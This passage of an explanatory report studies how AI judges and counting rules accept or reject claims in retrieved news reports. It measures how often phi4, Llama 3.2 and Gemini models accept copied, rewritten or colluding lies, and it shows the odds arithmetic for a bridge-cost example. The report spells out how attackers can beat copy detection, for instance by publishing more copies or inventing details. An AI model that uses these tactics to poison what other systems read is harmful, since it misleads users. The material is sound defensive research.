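| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads all reports | 85% | 75% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads one report per group | 84% | 65% | 80% | 69% |

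Requiring three reports did more harm than good. The rule accepted every copied lie, because each had eleven reports, and rejected three quarters of the truths, which had fewer than three. It stopped the colluding lies only because each had exactly two reports, so a third colluder would have gotten them accepted.

A copied lie has only one origin, but it can still pass a rule that requires two copy groups, because any copy the detector misses forms its own group and looks like a second source. The detector catches all ten copies with a probability of 0.92¹⁰, or 0.43, so it misses at least one with a probability of 0.57, which is the share of copied lies the rule accepted.

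A liar can improve these odds by publishing more copies. With 20 copies, the chance that the detector misses at least one rises to 81%. To keep that chance at 5% with ten copies, the detector would have to catch 99.5% of them. Requiring three groups would lower the share of accepted lies to about 19%, because the detector would have to miss at least two copies, but only about a fifth of the truths had three origins.

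How many true claims the two-group rule rejects also depends on how many come from a single source. When Metales and colleagues raised the share of single-source claims among the true ones from 20% to 80%, the rule went from accepting 80% of all true claims to accepting 22%. Over the same range, showing phi4 one report per group instead of all reports reduced the share of true claims it accepted by only 1 to 3 points, because a judge, unlike the rule, can accept a claim from a single source.

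Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted fewer copied lies when they saw one report per group. The rate fell from 56% to 35% for Llama and from 63% to 47% for Gemini Pro. Llama had needed the merging most because, when it read all the reports, 41% of the claims it accepted were lies, compared with 25% for a learner that accepted everything. With one report per group, Llama's figure fell to 33%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the least of the four models because it usually accepted the first report.

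The number of copies mattered much less once a claim had been accepted. A learner that trained on every report absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people, and one that trained on each claim once absorbed 83%. Removing copies helped this learner mainly by changing which claims the judge approved.

### Real articles with inserted claims

The simulation determined at random whether the detector caught each copy. Metales and colleagues then ran their detectors on 15,084 real news articles, inserting a claim after the first line of each. They put copied lies in groups of real reprints, rewritten lies in sets of ten rewrites by phi4, and colluding lies in pairs of independent articles about the same event. The system used both the wording comparison and the entity-novelty test, which checks a report for new names and figures.

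| What the judge read | Truths | Copied lies | Rewritten lies | Rewrites with invented details | Colluding lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| phi4, one report per group | 49% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34% | 56% | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, one report per group | 24% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 30% |

Merging sharply reduced the number of copied and rewritten lies that both judges accepted. It had no real effect on collusion, because the detectors almost never grouped the colluding articles. Merging also lowered the acceptance rate for true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama. Llama had accepted many true claims because it saw several copies of them, and merging removed those copies. In the version with collusion, merging made Llama's results worse overall, because Llama accepted as many lies as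 before but fewer truths. The share of lies among its accepted claims rose from 23% to 30%.

The result for copied lies is too favorable because the test was partly circular. Metales and colleagues used the wording detector to find the groups of reprints, then tested the same detector on them. The system therefore recognised 99.9% of these copies, compared with the 92% assumed in the simulation. The simulated figure of 33% is a more cautious estimate of how many copied lies phi4 would accept. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, because phi4 produced those texts independently of the detectors.

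For rewrites, the entity-novelty test produced the whole improvement. With the wording detector alone, phi4 still accepted 67% of the rewritten lies.

The two-group rule, without a judge, now accepted only 1% of copied lies, though the circular design helped it too. It accepted 10% of rewritten lies, 45% of lies with invented details and 99% of colluding lies, and it still rejected half of the truths.

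This test still did not use naturally occurring news. Each report of a claim contained the same inserted names, and all the rewritten lies came from the same 20 sets of rewrites. The judge received only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence, not the rest of the article. The test included only the two smaller judges. Even with the copies removed, phi4 accepted fewer than half of the true claims, a weakness that merging can't fix.

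### A decision on ten pages

Suppose a search about the new bridge returns ten pages, and the system sorts them by the origin of their main claims:

| Pages | Content | Copy group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The wire story and the five pages derived from it, all giving a cost of 48 million euros | Agency |
| 7–8 | The weekly paper's article and a regional site's reprint, both giving 84 million and citing the contract | Weekly paper |
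| 9 | A blog that gives 48 million without a source and adds that the builder will sue the town | Unknown |
| 10 | The town's traffic order, which bans trucks from the bridge in high winds | Town |

Seven pages give the wrong cost, 48 million, and two give the right one, 84 million. A rule that requires three reports accepts 48 million and rejects 84 million. A rule that requires two copy groups does the same if the system puts the blog in a group of its own.

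With one entry per group, the agency's figure and the weekly's each appear once, but only the weekly's has a source, the contract. The system marks the blog's origin as unknown. Suppose that a figure taken from a contract is right 95% of the time, an unsourced one is right 80% of the time, and there are 100 possible wrong figures. The weekly's report then favors 84 million by 1,900 to 1, and the agency's favors 48 million by 400 to 1. Together they favor 84 million by 4.75 to 1.

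If the blogger had gathered the figure independently, the blog would multiply the odds for 48 million by another factor of 400. But suppose there is a 90% chance that the blogger copied the wire story. The blog would then give 48 million with probability 0.98 if that figure is right and 0.90 if 84 million is right, a ratio of only 1.09. The odds for 84 million fall slightly, to about 4.4 to 1, or a probability of 81%, assuming one of the two figures is right.

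A single false split would reverse this result. If the detector missed the magazine's rewrite and the system counted it as an independent report, the odds would become about 92 to 1 in favor of 48 million. The system should therefore not automatically give a page the full weight of an independent source when the detector can't link it to any other page.

Whether 81% is enough depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer 84 million and mention the disagreement. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when the probability is above 90%. At 81%, it should then withhold a verdict, explain that the agency reports 48 million and the weekly paper cites a contract for 84 million, and look for the contract itself. Wu argues for using a fixed rule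 to make this decision, because a language model asked for a conclusion will usually give one regardless of the evidence.

The truck ban and the lawsuit each appear on only one page, so both counting rules reject them. The system should accept the ban and attribute it to the town, because the town made the rule and published the order. Further articles would probably just repeat the order. The only source for the lawsuit is a blogger who doesn't explain how they know about it. The system should neither confirm nor deny the lawsuit until it finds a court filing or a statement from the builder.
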